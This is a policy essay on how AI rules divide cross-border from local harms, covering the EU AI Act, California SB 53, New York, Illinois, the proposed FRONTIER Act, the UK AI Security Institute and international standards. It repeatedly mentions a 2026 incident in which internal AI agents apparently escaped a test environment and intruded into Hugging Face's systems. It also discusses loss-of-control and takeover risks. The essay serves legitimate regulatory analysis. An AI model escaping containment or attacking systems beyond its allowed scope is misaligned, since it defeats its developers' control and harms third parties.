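This division resembles the matching principle from environmental law. If a Dutch hiring tool discriminates against people in Portugal, the Portuguese authority can act against the tool on its own market. Inspecting products sold in Portugal does much less to protect the country from an outbreak started with a model's help, so for that the Portuguese depend on whoever supervises the model's provider. If the provider had its European office in Dublin and the Irish authority supervised it, that authority would answer to only about 1% of the EU's people, whereas the AI Office acts for all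 of them.

The EU could have chosen the same arrangement for other reasons. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and 27 national offices would have to compete to hire them. The Commission also supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) treats the two laws as a single approach, in which the Commission oversees companies whose services have become part of society's infrastructure. On that view, a company's importance matters more than whether its harms cross borders.

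The Digital Omnibus also fits poorly with the matching principle. The Omnibus assigns a hiring tool's supervisor according to who built the model inside it, although that doesn't affect where the rejected applicants live.

Leaving systems to national authorities has also put a wide variety of agencies in charge. Kaminski and Selbst report that Finland chose its transport and communications agency, Italy its cybersecurity agency, and some other countries their data protection authorities. They expect the agencies' different expertise and values to affect how countries enforce the Act. Variety is useful when each country's choices affect only its own people, because other countries can learn from the results. But a hiring tool can be sold throughout the Union, so lax enforcement in the provider's country can expose people elsewhere to harm until another authority steps in.

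### Harm that never reaches the Union

The AI Office's territory is the European Union, where about 450 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people live. How far the systemic-risk duties protect people elsewhere depends partly on whether a harm wholly outside the Union can count as a systemic risk.

A pandemic raises no difficulty, since it would reach Europe. In a harder case, criminals use a general-purpose model to shut down a network of hospitals in Kenya, and patients die. No European hospital uses the same software, and no European company loses money.

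There is a good argument that the Act doesn't require the provider to consider this. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, and Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks "at Union level". The Act's stated aim is to protect people against harmful effects "in the Union". Its main legal basis is the Union's power over its own market, which doesn't readily support a duty to protect Kenyan patients.

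The opposing argument starts from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A risk can affect the Union market through a model's reach or through its effects on public health, safety and other interests, and the definition doesn't say where those effects must happen. A provider whose model is popular in Europe arguably meets the market condition through reach alone, and then has to consider the model's dangers wherever they appear.

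Palumbo also favors a broad view of market impact. The Digital Services Act refers to systemic risks "in the Union", while the AI Act refers to an impact "on the Union market". Palumbo argues that this difference may not matter, because both laws rest on the Union's power over its market and because a wider harm to society can affect the market indirectly. This reading makes it easier to count damage to European democracy or public health, but it doesn't help the Kenyan patients much, since both phrases refer to the Union.

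A more practical reply is that a risk assessment covers what could happen, and before release a provider usually doesn't know whether an attacker will choose a hospital in Nairobi or one in Madrid. If the model makes both attacks easier, the danger to the Madrid hospital is enough to bring the risk under the Act, and safeguards against one attack will usually help against the other. A provider would struggle to show that a dangerous hacking ability threatens only people outside Europe.

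This reply fails when the danger varies by place. For example, a model's safeguards might stop people from producing election propaganda in French and German but not in Swahili. The damage would then fall almost entirely on East African elections. On the more natural reading of the Act, the provider could leave that risk out.

Even when a risk clearly counts, a provider might give little weight to harm outside the Union. Suppose a safeguard costs €100 million and would prevent €1 billion of expected harm from pandemics, spread evenly over the world's population. About €56 million of that harm would fall in the Union. A provider that counted only this share could conclude that the safeguard wasn't worth the cost, although the world would gain a net €900 million. The Code doesn't require providers to count this way, but a provider that wanted to could cite the words "at Union level" in support.

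### Accidents before a model goes on sale

A model can also harm people before anyone offers it in Europe. A company may deploy an AI model or system internally, which means making it available for use only within the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Some models are never released. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was one that OpenAI had kept for internal use.

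Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, and argues that it sometimes could. The argument can take four steps:

1. The Act applies to a provider that *puts a system into service*, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union".
2. The definition of an AI system makes no difference between use by staff and use by customers, so an agent that works only for its developer is still a system.
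3. According to a recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. There is an exception for some purely internal processes.
4. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider then has the duties that go with it.

The third step is the weakest. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the article on the Act's scope mentions "putting into service" for systems but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't add a duty the article leaves out. The fourth step matters because an internal hacking agent isn't a high-risk use under Annex III, so almost no duties would follow if the Act applied to the agent only as a system.

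Pistillo offers another way to cover models, based on the meaning of "placing on the market". A model must be supplied for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity". Under other EU rules, commercial activity includes use in a company's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they count some internal use as placing on the market.

#### Applying this to the July intrusion

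Pistillo wrote before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the argument runs into three difficulties there.

The first is location. It is unclear how courts will interpret "own use in the Union", but it would plausibly cover a company that gives staff in a European office access to an internal system. The condition would be hard to meet if only employees in the United States used OpenAI's agents. The Act also applies when someone uses a system's output in the Union, so an attack on a server in Paris could arguably count. But the recital on that rule refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone.

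The second is purpose. The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that only helps with scientific experiments could qualify, but not if it also writes code for the company's commercial products.

The third is timing. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads this as excluding work done before any deployment, internal or external. The exclusion would cover the July tests if OpenAI's model was not yet in real use, but it would be harder to claim if employees already relied on the model for their work.

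The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep the agents inside a closed environment. It would be odd to classify their escape as a trial that the company had chosen to run. It is also odd that a company that fails to contain a test's risks could keep legal protection that it might lose by being open about them.

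The case for applying the Act to a model that OpenAI never offers in the Union looks weak, because it requires favorable answers on location, purpose and timing. The Act works best for harms from products offered in the Union. A laboratory accident abroad may involve no product, so the Union has much less control over it.

California's law on frontier AI, by comparison, explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California can do this more easily because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

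### Does the Act neglect malicious use?

The Elcano Royal Institute checks the Act against nine ways in which people could deliberately use AI to do harm. It finds extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. Four others have partial coverage: disinformation, abusive content, fraud and cyberattacks. The remaining four have no direct coverage:

- biological and chemical weapons;
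- AI that someone deliberately sets loose with destructive goals;
- autonomous weapons;
- the use of AI to concentrate power.

If this is right, the Act deals best with a contained harm and badly with several of the worst spillovers. The institute accepts that the systemic-risk duties apply to weapons and rogue AI, but calls this coverage incidental because the duties are only general requirements to manage risk and report incidents.

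This fairly describes the Act's articles, which don't mention biological weapons. But the analysis leaves out the Code of Practice, which resolves much of the objection. Providers that follow the Code must always assess biological and chemical risks. They must also assess loss of control and cyber offence, which together include much of what a deliberately destructive AI agent might do, and manipulation, which improves the coverage of disinformation. The Digital Omnibus's ban on sexual deepfakes has since dealt with another of the institute's complaints.

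Two of the four remain. Autonomous weapons are still outside the Act. The Code includes concentration of power only as an example that providers should consider, and a company is unlikely to conclude that its own success is a systemic risk.

The institute is also right that the Act leaves out some malicious users. Someone who builds a destructive agent for personal, non-professional use has no deployer duties under the Act. Lawmakers relied on criminal law for such people, which avoids duplicating existing laws. The institute replies that prosecution is a weak deterrent when AI makes crimes easier and more tempting.

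The institute is mainly concerned that other countries may copy the Act without the European laws that fill its gaps. Contained harms would mostly be a problem for the country that copied it, but spillover harms would affect Europe too. If a country adopted rules like the high-risk ones but had no good laws against cybercrime, its hackers could still attack European hospitals.

### Who decides what systemic risk means?

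Carey argues that lawmakers didn't know what dangers general-purpose models would bring, so they turned their uncertainty into a legal category called systemic risk. In Carey's view, the category doesn't identify which harms the law is supposed to prevent, and its test of high-impact capabilities is a moving standard that regulators can set only by looking back at earlier models.

Carey argues that this hands important decisions to companies. They have the expertise and run the tests, so they will tend to concentrate on risks they can measure, and harm to fundamental rights is hard to measure. Carey cites the third draft of the Code, which moved such harm to a list of other risks for providers to consider.

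The final Code does much the same, so the criticism holds for bias and privacy. It is weaker for the worst spillovers, because a provider that follows the Code can't decide that biological weapons or loss of control are outside its responsibilities. Independent experts wrote the Code, although companies took part in the consultation. Companies still set their own limits for acceptable risk, however, and this may matter more than the choice of which risks to assess. Two providers could assess the danger of an outbreak, accept very different chances of causing one, and both believe they had followed the Code.

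Some uncertainty would remain however lawmakers wrote the Act. Carey gives the example of EU fishing law, which regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish was wise, because it left a poorer genetic stock to breed from. Carey uses the case to show what can happen when a law depends on unsettled science. The case also illustrates the risk of making a law precise too early. A fixed list of dangerous AI abilities written in 2021 might easily have left out the ability of AI agents to break out of their tests.

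Carey's last objection is to the line between models and systems, which lets a company build a product on a model with systemic risk and still have few duties if the product isn't on the high-risk list. For weapons uplift, putting most of the burden on the model's provider makes sense, because a safeguard in the model can protect every product that uses it. But some dangers appear only when another company gives the model new tools. For example, a start-up could connect a leading model to laboratory robots that handle viruses, and neither the high-risk rules nor the systemic-risk rules would require it to consider what might go wrong. Carey admits that stricter duties for such companies could overburden small firms.

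## Other ways to divide the rules, and the case against dividing them

Outside the EU, lawmakers and researchers have divided AI rules in other ways. California divides them by the size and type of disaster. Members of Congress want to split the work between Washington and the states. The UK has an institute that concentrates on security and leaves bias to others. An academic proposal from 2023 would set international minimum standards for shared dangers only. There is also a serious case against separate rules.

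### California's definition of a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Most of its duties concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will help cause a disaster above a certain size. An analysis by the California Assembly sets out the conditions. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of three things:

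- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 is somewhat arbitrary. When the California Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill, the threshold was more than 100 people.

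The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

A company can tell fairly exactly from California's definition which dangers to plan for. The definition has no geographic limit, so 51 deaths in Nairobi count the same as 51 in Los Angeles, whereas the EU requires providers to reduce systemic risks "at Union level".

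That is surprising if governments mainly count harm to their own people. California has about 39 million of the world's 8 billion people, so it would bear only about 0.5% of the harm from an evenly spread pandemic. Perhaps California passed the law because its voters care about outsiders, but the law is also fairly cheap to comply with. It mostly requires plans and reports, and it sets no limit on how much risk a company may accept.

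The main objection to California's approach is that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to whether its harm crosses borders. If an AI agent escaped its operator's control at a water-treatment plant in Sacramento and poisoned 60 people, this would count as a catastrophe under the law, even if every victim lived in the state that allowed the agent. But if a criminal group abroad used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would not count, because the $1 billion threshold applies to each incident separately.

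The July 2026 intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face shows another limit. California's list includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but nothing suggests that this one injured more than 50 people or did $1 billion of damage. California also makes developers report some smaller incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Two other states have copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version defined large developers as those whose spending on computation exceeded $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced this test and adopted California's definition.

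Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The biggest difference, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The audits start in 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Most of the Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

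### Washington and the states

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not yet passed a law to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. His stated reasons were that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders.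 He also called for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI.

The order's example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which protected people in Colorado from harms such as biased hiring. By the tests of location, permission and prevention, this is one of the clearest cases for leaving the decision to Colorado. The order's third reason is its best argument against doing so. If a developer changed one model for the whole country to satisfy Colorado, the rule would affect Texans who had no vote on it. That could easily happen with a general-purpose model, but it is less likely with a hiring tool because the vendor can change its settings for Colorado employers.

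Colorado has since replaced its law. In May 2026, the governor signed a version based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had already sued, but no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes the executive order, said that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements and that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

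In March 2026 the White House published a plan for a federal law that would bar states from regulating AI *development*, which the plan calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. This sounds like an argument from spillover, that AI development endangers people across state lines. One would expect a plan based on that argument to address the danger, but this one does not address the most catastrophic risks, such as AI agents out of control, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*.

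#### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require large developers to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months. In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI, though they could still regulate its use.

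The line between building and using AI is hard to draw. The draft bill would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. If Colorado required companies to test a hiring tool for bias before selling it, the state would call this a hiring rule. But the vendor might have to change how it trains the tool, so it could claim the state was regulating development. A letter from 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze on state laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

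The two representatives introduced a narrower bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses California's thresholds for casualties and damage but makes some changes to the types of incident, such as adding help with cyber weapons. It also counts any loss of control of a covered model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured, so it would be more likely than California's law to require a report of something like the July intrusion.

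Under the bill described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own agencies. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

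The bill comes close to separating spillover harms from contained ones. Colorado could still protect job applicants from an employer's biased software, while the federal government would supervise the developer whose model might help someone start an outbreak. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the safety reports and enforce the federal duties.

The federal government would also get a power that none of the three state laws provides. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A commentary from LawAI argues that legislation is needed because the government's existing powers were not designed for frontier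 AI and give affected companies no due process.

The bill's standard for acceptable risk is weaker. The largest developers would need outside experts to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected harm, and a $10 million safeguard would reduce the harm to $1 billion. The safeguard would be well worth its cost, but the model meets the standard without it.

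#### Should a federal rule be a minimum or a maximum?

The best argument for federal control is that Texans can die in a disaster that began at a company in California, and Texans don't vote for California's legislature. A national government represents both groups. It can also negotiate with China, which California can't do effectively. But if a pandemic spread evenly across the world, only about 4% of the people at risk would live in the United States, compared with about 0.5% in California, so federal control would still leave out 96% of them.

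Industry groups make a different argument, based on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Its head, Matt Schruers, warned at a December 2026 debate that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states, for instance, require online services to check users' ages while limiting the personal data that could prove them.

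That is a real problem, but it is a weak reason to override the laws on catastrophic risk. The three states use nearly the same definition and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The cost argument is strongest for rules on everyday products, where the harm is mostly local and a state has the best claim to decide for itself.

The states' best argument is that Congress could take away their rules and put little in their place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI". His own bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, failed in the state senate after the White House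 wrote to oppose it. Fiefia still accepts some division of labor, with the states handling deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

The spillover argument supports a federal minimum much better than a federal maximum. If each state ignores the benefits its rules bring to other states, it will tend to require too little safety, and a minimum corrects that. When Illinois requires an audit that California doesn't, people in both states are safer.

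A maximum makes sense only if a state might demand too much. This could happen if it gets a larger share of the benefits than of the costs. Suppose a state has 4% of the country's people but pays only 2% of an audit's cost, because the developers and their shareholders are elsewhere. If *c* is the audit's total cost and *B* the harm it prevents nationally, the state gains whenever

0.02c < 0.04B

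or c < 2B. It could therefore require audits that cost the country up to twice what they are worth. This is a better argument for a maximum than the number of state laws, but it doesn't fit California, which passed the first of the three laws even though OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, Trahan moved towards a federal minimum by publishing an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, which is a hard judgment to make when one law requires more audits and the other faster reports. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's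 director expected a comprehensive law within a year.

### Britain's institute drops bias

The UK has divided the work between institutions without passing a general AI law. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

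The advantage of this approach is that it lets specialists focus. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the government can't easily hire more. Testing hiring software takes different skills, and other bodies already do some of it. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published the results of its audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and it made almost 300 recommendations.

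The institute's remit doesn't exactly match the set of cross-border harms, because it includes some local ones, such as a British fraudster using AI to steal from British pensioners. The government seems to have chosen the dangers that would worry a home secretary or defence minister.

The main objection is that a well-funded team with access to the leading models no longer works on bias, and other regulators did not automatically gain such a team. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the government for explicitly removing bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The Information Commissioner can inspect a recruitment company but may not be able to find out why the American model inside the company's tool ranks women lower.

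The institute is also not a regulator. It tests models largely through voluntary cooperation with their developers and cannot forbid a release. Britain has therefore assigned the spillover harms to its best experts, but nobody has been given a general power to prevent those harms.

### An international minimum

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes common standards for dangers that countries share. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and enforcement met minimum standards. It would not license companies or AI projects itself. Countries could go beyond the minimum and make their own choices where their values differ.

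Members would enforce the standards through trade, by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell such a country the specialised chips that developers need, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

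Of the four approaches, this one follows the distinction most deliberately. It also addresses the problem of the careless country whose accidents endanger nineteen others. Suppose that country earns €5 billion a year selling AI products to the others, and meeting the standards would cost it €2 billion a year. It would be better off joining than losing those sales.

The plan works less well if the careless country sells little abroad or already has the chips it needs. Import bans would also be hard to enforce. Companies now use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so customs officers would have to look for more than the few AI products they might have imagined when Trager and colleagues wrote their paper. A ban on everything AI helped to make could stop most trade with the country, and a narrow ban might not hurt it enough.

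A further objection is that someone has to decide which dangers are shared. Governments can probably agree on pathogens. They are less likely to agree on political manipulation, because what one government considers disinformation, another may consider free speech. If negotiators left out every disputed danger, the minimum might be very low.

#### What governments have done since 2023

No government has created the organisation yet. The closest steps so far have been joint statements and shared research. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In November 2024, several governments launched a network of AI safety institutes to work together on testing. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among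 governments. None of these bodies can certify a country or penalise it for careless rules.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries planned the next exchange for November at the latest. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

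An incident channel deals with a spillover problem. If an AI agent from an American laboratory accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, an early warning could help China limit the damage and reassure it that nobody had ordered the attack. The two countries are also well placed to bargain, since each develops powerful models that could endanger the other. But the channel sets no standard for preventing accidents, and most of the countries at risk are not part of it.

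The table applies the four approaches to cases that separate them. For the American dispute it uses the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | UK institute | International minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's hiring tool is biased | Outside | Left to the states | Left to other regulators | Left to each country |
| A leading general-purpose model helps someone start an outbreak | Covered | Federal duties for the developer | Covered | Covered |
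| A leading general-purpose model gives bad drug advice in many hospitals | Outside | Left to other laws | Outside its main focus | Probably left to each country |
| A specialised biological model helps someone design a virus | Outside, because the model isn't general-purpose | Outside, for the same reason | Within its remit, but it can't forbid the release | Depends on the standards |

The specialised biological model is the most worrying case, because it could do as much damage as the general-purpose one. California and the FRONTIER Act leave it out for much the same reason as the EU's systemic-risk duties do. The British institute can study such models because its remit depends on the danger rather than the kind of model.

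### The case against separate rules

Some critics argue that the distinction sorts harms wrongly. Others accept the distinction but deny that governments should use it to divide rules or regulators.

#### One model, one set of tests

The same model can rank job applicants and explain virology, so two regulators may need access to the same company, documents and software. Suppose it costs €4 million to arrange secure access to an unreleased model, €1 million to test it for bias and €3 million to test it for dangerous knowledge. One team could do everything for €8 million, but two teams that each arranged their own access would spend €12 million, and the company would have to answer many of the same questions twice.

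Different countries can use the same tests of a model, which is a good reason to share access and results, but not to give one authority every decision. If a test measures how a model ranks male and female job applicants, Brazil and Japan can both use the results and still choose different rules for employers without endangering each other. But if tests show that the model could help someone make a pathogen, Japan has a strong interest in what Brazil allows.

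Joint testing also can't find everything. A test of the underlying model could easily miss a bias like the one in pymetrics' software, so someone would still have to check the finished tool in the jobs employers used it for.

The objection is therefore only to how the distinction is used. It does show that a regulator responsible for cross-border harm should also count the local harm its rules cause. If it made a model refuse most questions about viruses, medical students and doctors would lose useful answers, and a government that considered only the risk of an outbreak would probably make the model refuse too much.

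#### Harms that lose their regulator

Dividing the rules can also create gaps. Under the American proposals, for example, a start-up that connects a leading model to laboratory robots could end up with nobody inspecting its laboratory. A federal official might reasonably regard the start-up as a user of AI and leave it to the state, while a state official might reasonably think that catastrophic risk was now Washington's job.

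The simplest reply is to make one authority responsible for anything that no other authority covers. Congress could, for example, let states regulate any danger until a federal duty applies to it. A stronger version lets state and federal regulators both act on the same danger. If two regulators each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous product, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. In practice they would probably rely on many of the same company documents, so the real figure would be between 1% and 10%.

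Overlap costs money and can produce conflicting orders. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a danger like the laboratory robots, where a single failure could be disastrous, but not for a hiring tool, where a regulator can usually correct a mistake later.

Most gaps come from giving each authority *exclusive* power over one category, so this objection too is mainly about how governments use the distinction. It is also partly about the distinction itself, because harms don't stay in one category. If thieves steal the model behind an online service, a government may no longer be able to contain a harm that it could contain before. A law that fixes each AI system's category at release would not account for this.

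#### Small countries facing large companies

Calling a harm "local" can become an excuse for leaving a poor country to deal with it alone. If a company earns €1 million a year from its medical chatbot in a small country, and the government demands a safety fix that would cost €3 million a year, the company will probably leave. The government can ban the chatbot, but that won't get the country a safe one. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get back into Italy, but few companies would do as much for a country with two million people.

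If ten such countries demanded the same fix, the company would make it, because the fix would cost €3 million and refusing would lose it €10 million. The countries would not need a global treaty or the consent of the company's home government. The EU gives its smaller members the same advantage, since a company that might ignore Malta can't easily ignore the whole Union.

This objection goes further than the others because it challenges the prevention test. Foreign election manipulation counts as a spillover partly because the only rules that would stop it would do as much damage as the manipulation. One could similarly argue that a small country hasn't really prevented a harm if stopping it meant losing the country's only affordable source of medical advice.

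The two cases still differ, because the governments of a company's customers can make it repair its chatbot by acting together on their own markets, while victims' governments can't stop a foreign propaganda office that way. It therefore seems best to call the chatbot's harm contained at the level of the group. This label shouldn't decide whether a country gets help. It means only that the help can come from other buyer countries without the developer's government agreeing.

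#### Many local harms, one global crisis

The most serious objection to the distinction is that harms that are each local may have global effects in combination. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts *decisive* risk, where a single overwhelming event such as an AI takeover causes a catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, where smaller harms gradually weaken societies until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together these leave a society unable to recover from a shock it would once have survived, even though none of them would destroy it alone.

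Many of these harms look contained but can still affect other countries. A government that lets AI companies mislead its own voters mainly damages its own institutions, but if that damage makes the government worse at fighting cybercrime or keeping its agreements, other countries suffer too.

An example shows how this changes the home share. Suppose twenty countries each have an independent 30% chance that AI badly weakens their institutions. Each country where this happens suffers 100 units of damage at home. If it happens in at least ten countries, a global crisis follows and does another 1,000 units of damage, spread evenly over all twenty. The chance that ten or more countries are affected in this way is about 4.8%.

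Now suppose one country protects itself completely. It saves 30% of 100, or 30 units, at home. The chance of a global crisis also falls, to about 3.3%, because ten of the other nineteen would now have to weaken. More precisely, the reduction is about 1.54 percentage points, which is worth 15.4 units to the world, of which the country itself gets one-twentieth, or about 0.8. Its home share is therefore

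(30 + 0.8) ÷ (30 + 15.4) ≈ 68%

A regulator who looked only at the direct damage would have put it at 100%.

This would be a good reason to correct the estimate of home share, and sometimes to help other countries protect their institutions, but it doesn't follow that every local harm needs a common rule. In the example, most of the benefit still falls at home, so each country already has a strong reason to act. The numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh offers a conceptual argument and a scenario but doesn't measure how close any society is to a threshold. Biased hiring in one country might contribute almost nothing to a global crisis, while widespread manipulation of voters might contribute a lot.

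Governments would discover the difference only by comparing their records over several years, not by sorting harms once and then looking at each category separately. They would need to see, for example, whether people in countries with many AI-driven frauds also lose trust in their banks and courts, and whether this makes those countries less able to deal with attacks that reach their neighbors.
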